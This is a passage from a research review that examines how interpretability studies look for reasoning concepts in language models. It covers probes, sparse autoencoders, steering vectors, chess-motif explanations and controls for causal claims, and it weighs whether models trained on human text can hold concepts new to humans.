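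The researchers also tried an existing dictionary for the same model, trained on ordinary text without reward, but it did not separate the groups. Its silhouette score was 0.012 on the full set of features, and no single feature passed the selection threshold. The 50 features that differed most between the groups scored only 0.02 after projection. Selecting features afterwards was therefore not enough, and reaching 0.79 required training the dictionary on the selected traces.

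But one dictionary was trained on reasoning traces selected by reward and the other on general text, so they differ in both the type of text and the filtering. The missing control is a dictionary trained the same way on reasoning traces that weren't filtered by reward. If it separated the groups just as well, familiarity with this type of text would explain the result, and the filtering would have added nothing. If it failed, the filtering would matter, but the features could still represent whether a trace is complete. To rule that out, the researchers would also need to compare good and bad traces that were all complete and of similar length, selecting features on some traces and measuring the separation on others.

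### A perfect probe for an ambiguous label

Linear probes have the same weakness. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a 14-billion-parameter model represents deduction, induction and abduction (inferring the best explanation) differently. It used 250 questions for each kind of reasoning and drew each set from a different benchmark. At layer 32 of 40, a probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. Another probe identified the benchmark with the same accuracy, which was inevitable because the two labels coincided.

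The researchers then used regression to remove the part of the activations that could be predicted from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length. The probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing among three kinds.

This drop is less informative than it looks, because a linear probe's accuracy would have fallen to about chance whether or not the model represented the different kinds of reasoning. Each kind had its own benchmark, so removing the average differences between benchmarks also removed the average differences between kinds of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues accept that their procedure may remove real signal. Their results show that perfect accuracy in such a design isn't evidence of separate reasoning modes, but they don't show that the modes are absent. The probe also read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written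 any reasoning.

A steering test was also inconclusive. The researchers pushed the model from one supposed mode towards another on up to 15 questions it had previously answered wrongly, and it then got 40.0% of them right. When they used random directions of the same strength, the model averaged 31.7%, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.286). With so few questions, the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

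### Why sparse methods favour cues

Sparsity itself may make the problem worse. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, model an activation as the sum of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and a component that varies with the many ways of expressing the same reasoning:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The cue always lies along one direction, $v_1$, while $g$ is spread over many other directions. A penalty on the absolute size of each feature shrinks all the features by the same amount and sets the small ones to zero.

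Suppose the cue has size 1, and the other component also has a length of about 1 but is spread over 100 directions, with a typical size of 0.1 in each. If the penalty takes 0.2 off every entry, the cue keeps 0.8 of its size, or 64% of its squared length. The other component keeps only about 1% of its squared length, because few of its entries are larger than 0.2. The chess optimisation also minimises the sum of absolute values, so it too favours a difference concentrated in a few entries.

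Ma and colleagues then looked for this effect in real dictionaries. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that differed most between reasoning traces and ordinary web text. They inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each feature into text without reasoning. This significantly activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination. Some of these effects were small, but 23% to 66% of the features showed large effects in the 14 main combinations.

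For 248 of the features that passed this test, a language model wrote non-reasoning text meant to activate each feature and paraphrases of reasoning meant to leave it inactive. None of the 248 met the paper's criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. This second test is demanding, since the language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples. It would be useful to know how many features with an undisputed meaning, such as "this text is in French", would pass it. The paper also leaves open the possibility that reasoning is spread over many features, which a test of single features would miss.

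Reasoning traces are especially easy to tell apart from web text. Right and wrong attempts at the same mathematics problem are much more alike, and both usually contain words like "wait" and "therefore". This is one reason to form contrast pairs within a single problem.

### Differences within one problem

Suppose a model solves 80% of algebra problems and 20% of geometry problems, and a researcher collects equal numbers of attempts at each. Algebra then makes up 80% of the successes and 20% of the failures. Subtracting the average failure from the average success therefore leaves 0.6 times the difference between the average algebra and geometry activations, even if success has no effect on the activations. If the researcher instead subtracts failures from successes within each problem before averaging, the topic difference and the effect of difficulty both cancel exactly, because the two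 attempts contain the same problem.

Li, Guruprasad and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering*, apply this to individual attention heads. For problem $i$, they average a head's output over all tokens of the incorrect attempts and subtract the average for the correct ones:

$$\delta_i=\mu_{\text{incorrect},\,i}-\mu_{\text{correct},\,i}$$

They stack these differences from many problems and find the few directions that account for most of the variation, which they call an error subspace. They argue that the main directions in the raw activations from failed attempts would have reflected topic and difficulty instead. Keeping several directions also suits concept discovery better than a single average, since different problems can go wrong for different reasons.

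The algebra supports the argument, but Li and colleagues report no comparison with a subspace fitted to pooled activations, so we don't know how much the subtraction improved their results. Topic can also affect the measurements again when they apply the subspace, because a new attempt has no average of its own to subtract. They instead measure its distance from the average of all correct attempts at all problems. When they tested whether this distance could identify failed attempts, some heads had an AUC above 0.65. But they used the largest distance at any token, which tends to be higher in longer traces, so part of this result could come from length.

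Subtracting failed attempts from successful ones at the same problem does not remove the effect of length. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compares attempts at the same question and finds that length matters most for questions a model solves only some of the time, which are the only ones that provide contrast pairs. Accuracy on these questions was highest for attempts about as long as the average correct one, or slightly shorter, and fell for those much shorter or longer. A linear correction for length would miss part of this pattern. It is safer to pair each success with a failure of similar length and to use only attempts that reached a final answer.

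A probe that detects only outward form can still do well on new problems, as Bulut's three separable problems show. In two of them, the model had failed by answering without reasoning, and a probe trained on other problems ranked attempts well, with AUCs of 0.93 and 0.86 after four tokens. In the third, successes and failures had similar lengths. A probe trained on that problem alone reached 0.78, but the probe trained on other problems scored 0.33, worse than guessing.

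Three problems are too few for a firm conclusion, and the third had only 17 failures. Still, the pattern suggests that a vector shouldn't be kept just because it works on several problems. Answering too soon looks much the same across problems, so a vector for it will transfer easily, while a specific mathematical idea may help with only a few. A transfer test therefore needs to be combined with a test that a vector can't pass by capturing only outward form.

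### Nearby negatives

The best such test so far is in Press and Golubev's *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026). They ask language models to explain why Stockfish prefers one move to another. Each explanation consists of motifs, short Python functions that return true or false for a board. A good motif should return true for positions after the better move and false for positions after the weaker one.

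Many motifs separate the two sets of positions by accident. In one example, "Black has a pawn on d6" does so but hardly explains the advantage. To catch such motifs, Press and Golubev construct nearby negatives. They follow a good line for several moves, then have the player with the advantage make a weaker move, followed by Stockfish's best reply. The advantage is gone in the resulting position, which differs from its good counterpart only in the last move by each side, neither of which is a capture. If the pawn is still on d6, the motif is true of both positions and fails the test.

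For each of 100 starting positions, the model sees four boards that follow the better move (positives) and four that follow the weaker one (negatives). It never sees a nearby negative. The researchers then test each motif $f$ on eight unseen boards of each type and take the lowest of three accuracies:

$$\text{score}(f)=\min\big\{\Pr(f=1\mid \text{positive}),\ \Pr(f=0\mid \text{negative}),\ \Pr(f=0\mid \text{nearby negative})\big\}$$

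A motif that is right on seven of the eight positives, all eight negatives and three of the eight nearby negatives therefore scores 37.5%. Averaging the three accuracies would give it 75%.

Press and Golubev's method, BinProp, has a language model propose motifs one at a time for 100 rounds. A program checks each motif on 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions. The program keeps a motif if it is true at least one percentage point more often in the winning positions and doesn't largely duplicate an earlier one. To explain a particular move, BinProp chooses the kept motifs that best combine a large gap with a good fit to the eight boards shown. The table gives average scores for Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, and for all eight models tested.

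| Game | Fable 5, asked directly | Fable 5, BinProp | Eight models, asked directly | Eight models, BinProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 3.1% | 29.6% | 7.9% | 23.5% |
| Go | 15.9% | 31.4% | 15.2% | 27.6% |
| Draughts | 35.5% | 24.1% | 35.3% | 43.9% |
| Shogi | 26.9% | 32.7% | 23.9% | 31.1% |

When asked directly about chess, the models often wrote motifs that checked for particular pieces on particular squares. One required White's queen on d1 and Black's on a5, which was true of every nearby negative, so it scored zero. BinProp's motifs did much better, although BinProp reduced Fable 5's score in draughts. BinProp doesn't use the nearby negatives, so they exposed the weakness of the direct explanations but didn't produce the improvement. The improvement probably came largely from requiring each motif to hold across many positions and then checking that it fitted the case at hand.

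Even the best chess scores are low. A function that tossed a coin for every board would average about 35%, because the score is the lowest of three accuracies, each measured on eight boards, and the lowest is usually below one half. An average of 29.6% therefore doesn't show that a typical motif can tell a good position from a nearby negative. Separate averages for the three types of board would show more clearly whether it can. Some independent evidence suggests that the score is meaningful. Press and Golubev used sets of ten motifs to predict which of two continuations Stockfish would rate higher, and predictions from sets with higher average scores matched Stockfish's ratings more often (a correlation of 0.66).

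Fifteen titled players, mostly FIDE Masters, also compared pairs of explanations without being told which method produced each one. In 232 choices, they preferred BinProp's explanation 59.9% of the time, with a 95% interval from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the preference could be chance. Two players who judged the same question agreed only 63% of the time. On questions where everyone agreed, the explanation with the higher score won 77.5% of the choices, with an interval from 52.9% to 95.2%. This suggests that the score only loosely tracks what strong players find convincing.

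A correct explanation can also lose points because of nearby negatives. Suppose the best move gains control of an open file, and the player later loses the advantage through a careless king move. The player still controls the file, so a motif about the file is also true of the nearby negative and loses points, even though it correctly explains the first move. The test is therefore more reliable at rejecting superficial motifs than at recognising good ones.

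### A nearby negative for a proof

BinProp doesn't read activations, but its test could carry over to concept vectors. The AlphaZero researchers had already used something similar when fitting their vectors, since some of their rejected lines diverged from the chosen line only after several moves. A researcher working on a language model could fit a vector on some late branches and test it on held-out ones.

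For every whole number $n$, $n^3-n is divisible by 6. A good proof factors it into $n(n^2-1)$ and then $(n-1)\,n\,(n+1)$. Of three consecutive whole numbers, one is a multiple of 3 and at least one is even, so the product is a multiple of 6. A nearby negative could keep the first step and then write $(n-1)\,n\,(n-1)$. It has the same length and layout and differs in only one sign, but the argument about consecutive numbers no longer works.

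This kind of mistake is fairly subtle, because the cited rule, factoring a difference of squares, is the right one and only its result is wrong. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that models have more trouble pinpointing such errors than errors where the cited rule doesn't apply. But a vector that passes this test might represent only whether the algebra is correct.

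A weaker move in chess is still legal, so a closer equivalent is a true step that doesn't help. After $n(n^2-1)$, the weaker continuation could be that one of the two factors must be even. This establishes divisibility by 2 but brings the proof no closer to divisibility by 3. Both continuations are then valid mathematics in the same style, and the main difference is that only the good one uses the idea of three consecutive numbers.

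A proof has no opponent to exploit a weaker step, and the model can return to the better idea a few lines later. The researcher therefore has to define "losing the advantage" using a length limit, for example as a large drop in the share of continuations that complete the proof within 500 tokens. The problem should also be one that the model rarely solves without the shared opening. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), a study of corrupted reasoning, explains why: if a model can answer from the question alone, its success after a step is corrupted doesn't show whether the step mattered.

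These pairs are probably easier to find by starting from a successful trace, stopping at a late point where most continuations succeed, and sampling weaker next steps until one sharply lowers the success rate. Failed traces may not be the best source. Subhnil and colleagues found that in most traces with a fatal step, the chance of success was already low just before that step, and it was above 25% in only some.

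### A nearby negative for a program

Programs make this easier because tests can show whether a small change matters. Suppose a function checks whether two different entries in a list add up to a target. For each number, a correct version checks whether the number needed to complete the sum is already stored, then stores the current number. The nearby negative stores the current number before checking. Given a list containing only 3 and a target of 6, it stores the 3, then finds it and wrongly reports a pair. The two programs contain the same lines in a different order, so neither length nor vocabulary can distinguish them.

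Close pairs are not enough on their own, since the directions that Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues fitted to such pairs were no better at ranking ordinary candidates. This is a good reason to copy BinProp's rule of taking the lowest score. A researcher could measure how often a vector ranks a correct program above an ordinary failure at the same task and how often above a nearby negative, then use the lower figure. A vector for length might do well on the ordinary failures but would do no better than guessing, or about 50%, on the nearby negatives. A vector for one particular slip might do well on the nearby negatives but would do no better than guessing on the ordinary failures.

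## Whether features that predict success also help to produce it

A vector could rank good proofs above nearby negatives every time and still have no effect on how the model writes a proof. Suppose one entry of an activation tracks how well the work is going, and later layers use it. A second entry is a cleaner copy that no later layer uses. A probe trained to predict success will put most of its weight on the cleaner copy, so steering along the probe's direction will change almost nothing.

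*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) compares features that predict truth with features that affect a model's answers, using a truth probe in the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. The researchers ranked sparse autoencoder features by how closely they align with the probe, and separately by how strongly they affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common. Removing 16 of the shared features changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%, compared with about 6% for features from the probe's list alone and 1% for random ones. When the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12% for shared features and 8.5% for those from the probe's list alone, so the probe's own features do have some effect.

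A feature can affect the answer without making it better. On 800 statements, removing shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four the other way, and accuracy did not rise. A vector for good reasoning has to change the output for the better, and the amplification test on AlphaZero was meant to check this.

### A puzzle that shows when a search has gone wrong

In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) looked for such a vector in a setting they could control completely. Their task, ChainSearch, is an arithmetic puzzle with six numbers and a target between 100 and 999. Each move adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers and replaces them with the result. The model writes out every move, and when it abandons a line of moves, it writes a marker and restores an earlier state.

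A program can work out whether a state can still reach the target. In a smaller version with the numbers 2, 5 and 10 and a target of 20, adding 2 and 5 leaves 7 and 10, which can make only 3, 17 or 70. The model then has to go back and multiply 2 by 10. The program can therefore label every step as well as the final answer.

One of the paper's examples is wrong, however. It says 425 cannot be made from 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450, but 450 − 50 ÷ (3 − 10 ÷ 10) equals 425 and follows all the rules. If the labelling program made the same mistake, some of the labels for individual steps are also wrong, but the labels for final answers would not be affected.

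The model has only 3 million parameters. Nwadike and colleagues trained it from scratch, first on about 7 million random explorations and then on about 800,000 worked searches. It solved 71% of new problems. They then trained probes at many points in the traces, on every attention head and on the other main parts of the network. Probes for the final answer did better than chance early in a trace and reached an AUC of about 0.94 by the end.

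By the end, the model has usually written whether it found the target, and a probe can pick this up, which explains part of that score. The early signal may reflect how hard each problem is, because the probes compared traces from different problems. Still, the activations clearly contain information about success.

The researchers built steering vectors in three ways. They used the probe's weights, the average activation for successes minus the average for failures, and a vector $v$ optimised directly for the right answer:

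$$\min_v \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(M(h_i+v),\,a_i\big)$$

Here $M$ is the frozen model, $h_i$ is its activation on problem $i$, $a_i$ is a correct final expression, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss that falls as the model gives $a_i$ a higher probability.

None of the three steering vectors gave a consistent gain on 256 test problems. Steering attention heads with the difference of averages corrected five answers and spoiled four. The optimised vector corrected five and spoiled three, and the probe's weights, applied to all 22 heads, corrected three and spoiled seven. Reversing the sign or choosing heads at random made no consistent difference. Steering at every step changed more answers, mostly for the worse. The vectors did change how long the model searched and how often it backtracked.

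These tests would have shown a large benefit but could have missed a small one. Five corrections against three is a gain of 0.8 percentage points with a standard error of 1.1, so a true gain of up to about 3 points would fit the data. The researchers also compared steering strengths on only 16 validation problems per setting, too few to find the best strength reliably.

A fixed vector may be the wrong tool for this task. It adds the same numbers to the activations for every problem, but the right next move is 10 × 50 in one problem and 25 − 1 in another. A vector can push the model towards a general way of working, but it cannot contain the solution to each puzzle.

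### Choosing heads by their effect on the first word

Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, published in the same month, got large gains from a direction that also separates right answers from wrong ones. They gave a model mathematics problems with an instruction to answer directly, graded the answers, and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token of the prompt. For each head they computed a direction $\theta$ and a score $s$:

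$$\theta=\frac{\mu_+-\mu_-}{\lVert\mu_+-\mu_-\rVert},\qquad s=\Delta p^{\top}\,W_U\,W_O\,\sigma\,\theta$$

$\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are averages over the problems the model got right and wrong, respectively, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's output along $\theta$. The matrix $W_O$ carries the head's output into the rest of the network, and $W_U$ turns the result into logits. $\Delta p$ is how much more often each token begins a right answer than a wrong one. Steering adds $\alpha\sigma\theta$ to the head's output, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.

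Suppose "To" begins right answers 30 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and a dollar sign begins wrong answers 30 points more often. If a head's vector raises the logit of "To" by 0.2 and lowers that of the dollar sign by 0.1, its score is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.09. A head that raises both by 0.2 scores zero, even if its activations separate right answers from wrong ones well. COMPASS steers the eight heads with the highest scores in the last layer or last few layers.

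On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 83.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 76.2% to 89.8% for Qwen3 4B and from 49.4% to 88.0% for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4. Dutta and colleagues give the average gain as 16 points, although these three gains average 23. Vectors fitted on GSM8K also raised Llama's accuracy on altered versions of the problems, from 60.4% to 71.1%.

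The choice of heads mattered a great deal. An earlier method, inference-time intervention, picks the heads whose activations best predict success. Steering those heads with the same kind of direction lowered accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and benchmark. Llama's accuracy on MATH-500, a harder set, fell from 42.4% to 23.6%. The comparison may be somewhat unfair, because the researchers tried only strengths from 8 to 32 standard deviations, and weaker steering might have done less damage. But a control with random heads also suggests that the choice matters. Llama scored 41.1% on MATH-500 with eight random heads from the same layer, compared with 45.0% with the chosen heads and 40.8% without steering in that run. With a random direction at the chosen heads, it scored 39.7%.

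Reversing the direction cut Llama's accuracy on GSM8K to 46.8%, from 65.0% without steering in that experiment. Dutta and colleagues take this as confirmation that the direction points towards correctness. Harm from reversal is weak evidence by itself, because reversal can do harm even when steering forward doesn't help. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) found this in *A Heckler in the Hidden State* with models that write code by filling in a masked text over several passes. Steering one of these models along a correctness direction lowered the share of tasks on which it passed the tests from 43.3% to 38.8%, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 29.8%. With COMPASS, steering forward also raised accuracy, so its direction does control something that affects accuracy.

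### Working out an answer when told not to

The answers make it fairly clear that the vector makes the model work through a problem even when the prompt tells it to answer at once. In one problem, half of Mary's 30 sheep each give 1 kg of milk a day and the other half give 2 kg. Asked for a direct answer, Llama wrote 15 kg. With steering, it began with "To", worked out 15 kg and 30 kg for the two halves, and added them to get 45 kg.

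The labels for right and wrong answers probably already separated answers the model worked out from answers it simply stated. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, by He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), tests the same Llama model on the same benchmark as COMPASS, but with a different instruction to answer directly. Its answers averaged 17 tokens and were right 24.5% of the time, while the "direct" answers in COMPASS averaged 93 tokens and were right 66.8% of the time. Many of the COMPASS answers must have included some working. Right answers would then come disproportionately from cases where the model ignored the instruction, and the direction from wrong to right would largely be the direction from stating an answer to working one out.

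The position of the heads fits this reading. In Llama, all eight are in the last layer. A change there affects the choice of the next token, but no later layer can pass it on to other tokens. The vector can therefore influence the rest of the solution only through the tokens it makes the model write.

An obvious control would be to start the answer with the word "To" without changing the activations. Dutta and colleagues report no such test, but Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, ran one on a similar vector, which they trained with reinforcement learning in the last layer of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The vector mainly made "To" more likely as the first token, and adding "To" to the prompt of the unmodified model gave about three-quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama 3.1 8B, the favoured word was "Step". The vector helped less there,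 and when the model always chose its most probable token, adding the word worked better than adding the vector.

He and colleagues found a similar switch with a sparse autoencoder. When they increased one feature at only the first generated token, Llama's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 24.5% to 73.3%. The feature doesn't just respond to the vocabulary of reasoning, since it was less active when the model had to restate a problem with "First" and "Next" but without calculating than it was under the plain direct prompt. He and colleagues describe it as a sign that the model has entered a reasoning mode, and say it is a poor predictor of whether the answer will be right.

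### Why steering worked in one study and failed in the other

The smallest model in COMPASS has more than a thousand times as many parameters as the ChainSearch model, but this difference in size can't be the whole explanation. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) tested the same 8-billion-parameter Llama on 1,273 medical questions. The model sometimes failed on questions it usually answers correctly, and a probe could tell these failures from correct answers 81.5% of the time. But none of the 29 ways of steering with fixed vectors reliably raised accuracy.

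The choice of heads may explain part of the difference. Nwadike and colleagues ranked heads by how well they separate right from wrong, which is close to the rule that did badly in the COMPASS comparison. Nobody has tried the COMPASS score on ChainSearch. However, the directly optimised vectors in ChainSearch were fitted to their effect on the output and did no better than the others.

The model's behavior before steering is the difference that best fits all the results. The first four rows below are all for Llama 3.1 8B.

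| Study | Without steering, the model | Change in accuracy with steering (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, GSM8K | Gave very short answers | +48.8 |
| Dutta and colleagues, GSM8K | Gave short answers, often with some working | +16.9 |
| He and colleagues, GSM8K | Reasoned step by step | +4.8 |
| Liu, medical questions | Reasoned step by step | −0.2 |
| Nwadike and colleagues, ChainSearch | Wrote out a full search | +0.8 at best |

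Steering helped less when the model already did more reasoning. A high starting score leaves less room for improvement, which could explain some of this in the third row but not in the last two, where the model still got roughly 30% of the problems wrong. The ChainSearch model had also learned only one way of writing a solution, so there was no better one for a vector to activate.

### A concept or a switch between habits

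"Work it out before answering" technically fits the AlphaZero researchers' definition of a concept, but anyone can explain it in one sentence, and the model already has it. Llama scored 83.4% on GSM8K when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, almost exactly the same as COMPASS. The equivalent of the weaker student in the chess study would be a model that can't work out an answer even when asked to.

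One could object that chess concepts also help the player choose among things they can already do. Every grandmaster knows how to move a queen back to c1, and AlphaZero could teach them when to do it. Knowing when to check a result or abandon an approach might be the same kind of knowledge. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) gives this idea some support. The researchers fitted vectors for 5 to 15 types of reasoning step in a base model, and used a trained reasoning model to decide where to apply each one. When the reasoning model had been trained only by reinforcement learning, this closed about 76% of the gap between the two models. Applying a randomly chosen type of step closed only 20% to 28% in the two model pairs tested, so much of the benefit came from the choice of step.

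That argument makes the COMPASS vector look less like a concept, because the researchers apply it to every problem, whatever the problem needs. In the experiment by Venhoff and colleagues, the reasoning model determined when to use each vector, so the combined system had to consult it throughout. The vectors were habits, and a search for new concepts should probably look instead at whatever selected them.

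The same experiment closed only about 11% of the gap for reasoning models trained wholly or partly on demonstrations. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that this training teaches new kinds of reasoning steps as well as when to use them, though they accept that their vectors may have been a poor fit. If the suggestion is right, these models are a more promising place to look for reasoning steps that the base model lacks.

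### How answers draw on the reasoning before them

The studies so far leave open whether a correctness direction can help a model that already reasons at length. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, report small gains in exactly that situation. They studied models that write a long trace and then a short answer, and measured which part of the trace each answer token draws on through its attention heads. For answer token $i$, the centre of its attention is

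$$y_i=\sum_j t_j\,\tilde P_{ij},$$

where $t_j$ is the position of trace token $j$ on a scale from 0 to 1 and $\tilde P_{ij}$ is the share of attention it receives. A token that gives 75% of its attention to a point 0.2 of the way through the trace and 25% to a point at 0.6 has its centre at 0.3.

In correct solutions, this centre tends to move steadily forward as the answer proceeds, and attention keeps returning to key steps such as the plan and the conclusion. Three annotators looked for this pattern in 200 solutions and agreed on 197. Of these, they found it in 159 of the 171 correct solutions and 3 of the 26 incorrect ones.

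Chen and colleagues then kept the correct solutions with the most orderly pattern and the incorrect ones with the least, and took the difference between their average activations. Across three models and three benchmarks, the resulting vectors raised accuracy by 0.6 to 2.3 points, compared with 0 to 0.9 for vectors from ordinary correct and incorrect solutions. Other ways of building the vectors gained up to 2.6 points. A score of 88% on GSM8K has a standard error of 0.9 points, so any one of these gains could be due to chance. The fact that all of them were positive is stronger evidence, although they share models and test problems. The ChainSearch results do not rule out gains of this size, which were too small for those tests to detect.

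It is less certain that the vectors work by improving how the model uses the trace when it writes the answer. The researchers steered the model while it wrote both the trace and the answer, so the trace may have improved too. A tidy trace could also produce an orderly pattern. A cleaner test would keep the trace fixed and steer the model only while it writes the answer. The best cases to test would be like one the paper describes, where the trace reaches the right result but the answer is still wrong. Steering could then help only by changing how the model uses the trace.

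### Controls for a causal claim

Before claiming that a vector represents a good idea, researchers should try simpler ways of getting the same improvement. These include adding the word that the vector makes more likely and asking the model in plain language to reason step by step. If either works as well, the vector has probably triggered a known behavior. The main test should use a model that is already reasoning as well as it can.

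The next comparisons are with random vectors of the same size applied in the same place, and with the same vector applied in other places. Venhoff and colleagues found that random vectors made their models worse than no steering at all, which shows that an arbitrary disturbance does not produce the gain. It also helps to count corrected and spoiled answers separately, as Nwadike and colleagues did, because a vector that corrects many answers and spoils many others can seem to have no effect on average.

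Removing a direction tests whether the model needs it, but the result can be ambiguous. When Liu removed the direction for medical failures, accuracy fell by 3.6 points, even though the direction had seemed to represent a kind of failure. Removing random directions changed accuracy by only 0.3 points on average. Liu suggests that the direction overlaps with others the model needs for the task, but accepts that the model may need this one for correct reasoning. Tiwari and colleagues checked that the model still gave a valid "True" or "False" after each removal, which rules out the simplest kind of damage.

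Negative results need controls as well. Liu successfully used the same code to steer the model with a vector for refusing requests, so a programming error is unlikely to explain his failures. He also trained a small network that adjusts each activation according to its current value. This raised accuracy by 2.8 points, which shows that a fixed vector can fail where a more flexible intervention succeeds.

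Detecting a small gain takes many test problems. In ChainSearch, steering changed whether the answer was right in about 3.5% of problems. At that rate, a gain of one point needs about 1,400 problems to reach two standard errors. The researchers used 256 or 512 of the 16,114 problems available. Liu's removal experiment changed the result for 24% of questions, and at that rate the same gain would need nearly 10,000 questions to reach two standard errors.

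The most informative control for a specific concept is to test its vector on problems where the concept shouldn't help. A vector for the idea that one of three consecutive numbers is a multiple of 3 should raise the success rate on divisibility problems that depend on this idea. If it raised the success rate on geometry problems by the same amount, it would more likely be making the model work more carefully in general.

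## Whether a model trained on human text can hold concepts unknown to humans

A vector could pass all of these controls and still represent something every mathematician knows. AlphaZero was a natural place to look for unfamiliar ideas because it was trained without human games. Language models learn first from human text, so some people doubt that they can hold any concept humans lack. Whether that doubt is justified depends partly on what "unknown" means.

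### Four meanings of "unknown"

Some concepts are unknown only in that nobody has named them. An experienced nurse may see that a patient is about to get worse without being able to explain how they can tell. A network could represent a similar distinction, and a researcher searching the network with labelled examples would have no label for it.

Low probe accuracy for human concepts doesn't show that a model holds concepts unknown to humans. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a chess program with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. Probes recognised themes such as knight outposts with 70% to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but with only 50% to 65% by layer 15 of 18. The paper concludes that the deeper layers have drifted towards alien representations. A simpler explanation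 is that those layers discard information no longer needed for choosing a move. The decline isn't inevitable either, since the AlphaZero researchers' vectors for themed puzzles still worked well late in that network.

A concept can also be unknown in the sense that no single person holds it, because one specialist knows half of it and another knows the rest.

People may also know an idea well but not see that it applies. Much of what the grandmasters saw from AlphaZero was of this kind. Schut and colleagues write that its concepts often combine familiar chess ideas in ways that depart from traditional principles. They conjecture that people develop early biases about which ideas matter in which positions, while AlphaZero formed its own associations without those biases.

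Lastly, a concept could be impossible for humans to learn. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's knowledge is not beyond human grasp, but their method could hardly have shown otherwise. They kept only concepts that a weaker network could learn, then tested whether grandmasters improved. If the grandmasters had failed to learn, it might have been because the lessons were poor or the time too short, rather than because the concepts were beyond them.

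Schut and colleagues use "super-human knowledge" to mean both new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge and knowledge people don't yet have. They exclude a program's advantage in raw computation. Separating knowledge from computation is also useful in mathematics, where a proof can be too long for anyone to check by hand even though a person could learn every idea in it.

### The argument that a model has nothing new

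Sceptics argue that a language model can't hold a concept unknown to everyone, because people wrote its training text and a model can learn only what its training data contain. For this to follow, they must also assume that some person already knows whatever the text contains, but they leave this premise unstated.

The first premise is roughly true of a base model, although the text also includes tables, logs and game records that nobody has studied closely. Whether the second is true depends on what "contain" means. Suppose a thousand doctors each write up one patient who took a certain drug and then slept badly. No doctor sees a second case, so nobody notices the connection. A model trained on all the reports can still learn that insomnia often follows that drug. If "contain" means "state", the second premise is false, because no report stated the connection. If it means "state or imply",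 the second premise is more plausible, but the unstated premise is false, because nobody knew about the connection.

In *Transcendence*, for example, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on chess games written out as text, one character at a time. The training data contained only the moves and the result, with no rules or board, yet the models learned to play whole games well enough to earn a rating. Humans already know the rules of chess, but the models had to learn them from the games alone.

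A model can also get beyond what any writer knew by combining ideas from different fields. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one of its models. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) examines the work on 38 prominent problems and often finds established methods used in settings where they seemed to have no precedent. A 1983 theorem about a type of map without approximate fixed points helps settle a question about an infinite group, and a 2009 theorem about simple circuits contributes to a result in number theory. Both theorems were already in print, so the new step was seeing that they applied. A thousand methods and a thousand problems make a million pairs, far more than any mathematician could consider.

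### Averaging out mistakes

Zhang and colleagues designed their chess experiment to test the sceptic's strongest point, which is that a model trained to predict what people do should, it seems, do no better than they do. The researchers call it transcendence when a model outperforms the best of the people who produced its data.

Their theory treats the training data as the work of $k$ players, where $f_i(y\mid x)$ is the probability that player $i$ chooses move $y$ in position $x$. A model that imitates them perfectly learns the average,

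$$\bar f(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y\mid x).$$

If the model chooses moves with these probabilities, its expected result is the average of the players' results, which can't be higher than the best player's. So the sceptic is right about a perfect imitator, at least under the paper's simplifying assumptions.

The conclusion changes with the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours its most probable option. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, and the other 60% are spread evenly over six weaker moves. A model that samples moves in proportion to how often players choose them plays the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature close to zero, it almost always plays the most common move, which is the best one. This works like a vote among the players, and it removes mistakes that differ from player to player.

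To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained each model on chess games from Lichess, using only players rated below a certain limit. They rated the models over 300 games against Stockfish. With limits of 1000 and 1300, the models reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. A player with a 500-point advantage should score about 95%, so the model with the 1000 limit was far stronger than anyone it had learned from. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions, which fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious mistake.

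The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues connect this to a lack of diversity in its data, since a vote helps only if the voters make different mistakes. Another possible explanation is the models' size. All three had only 50 million parameters, and a network that small may not have been able to play much above 1500 under these conditions.

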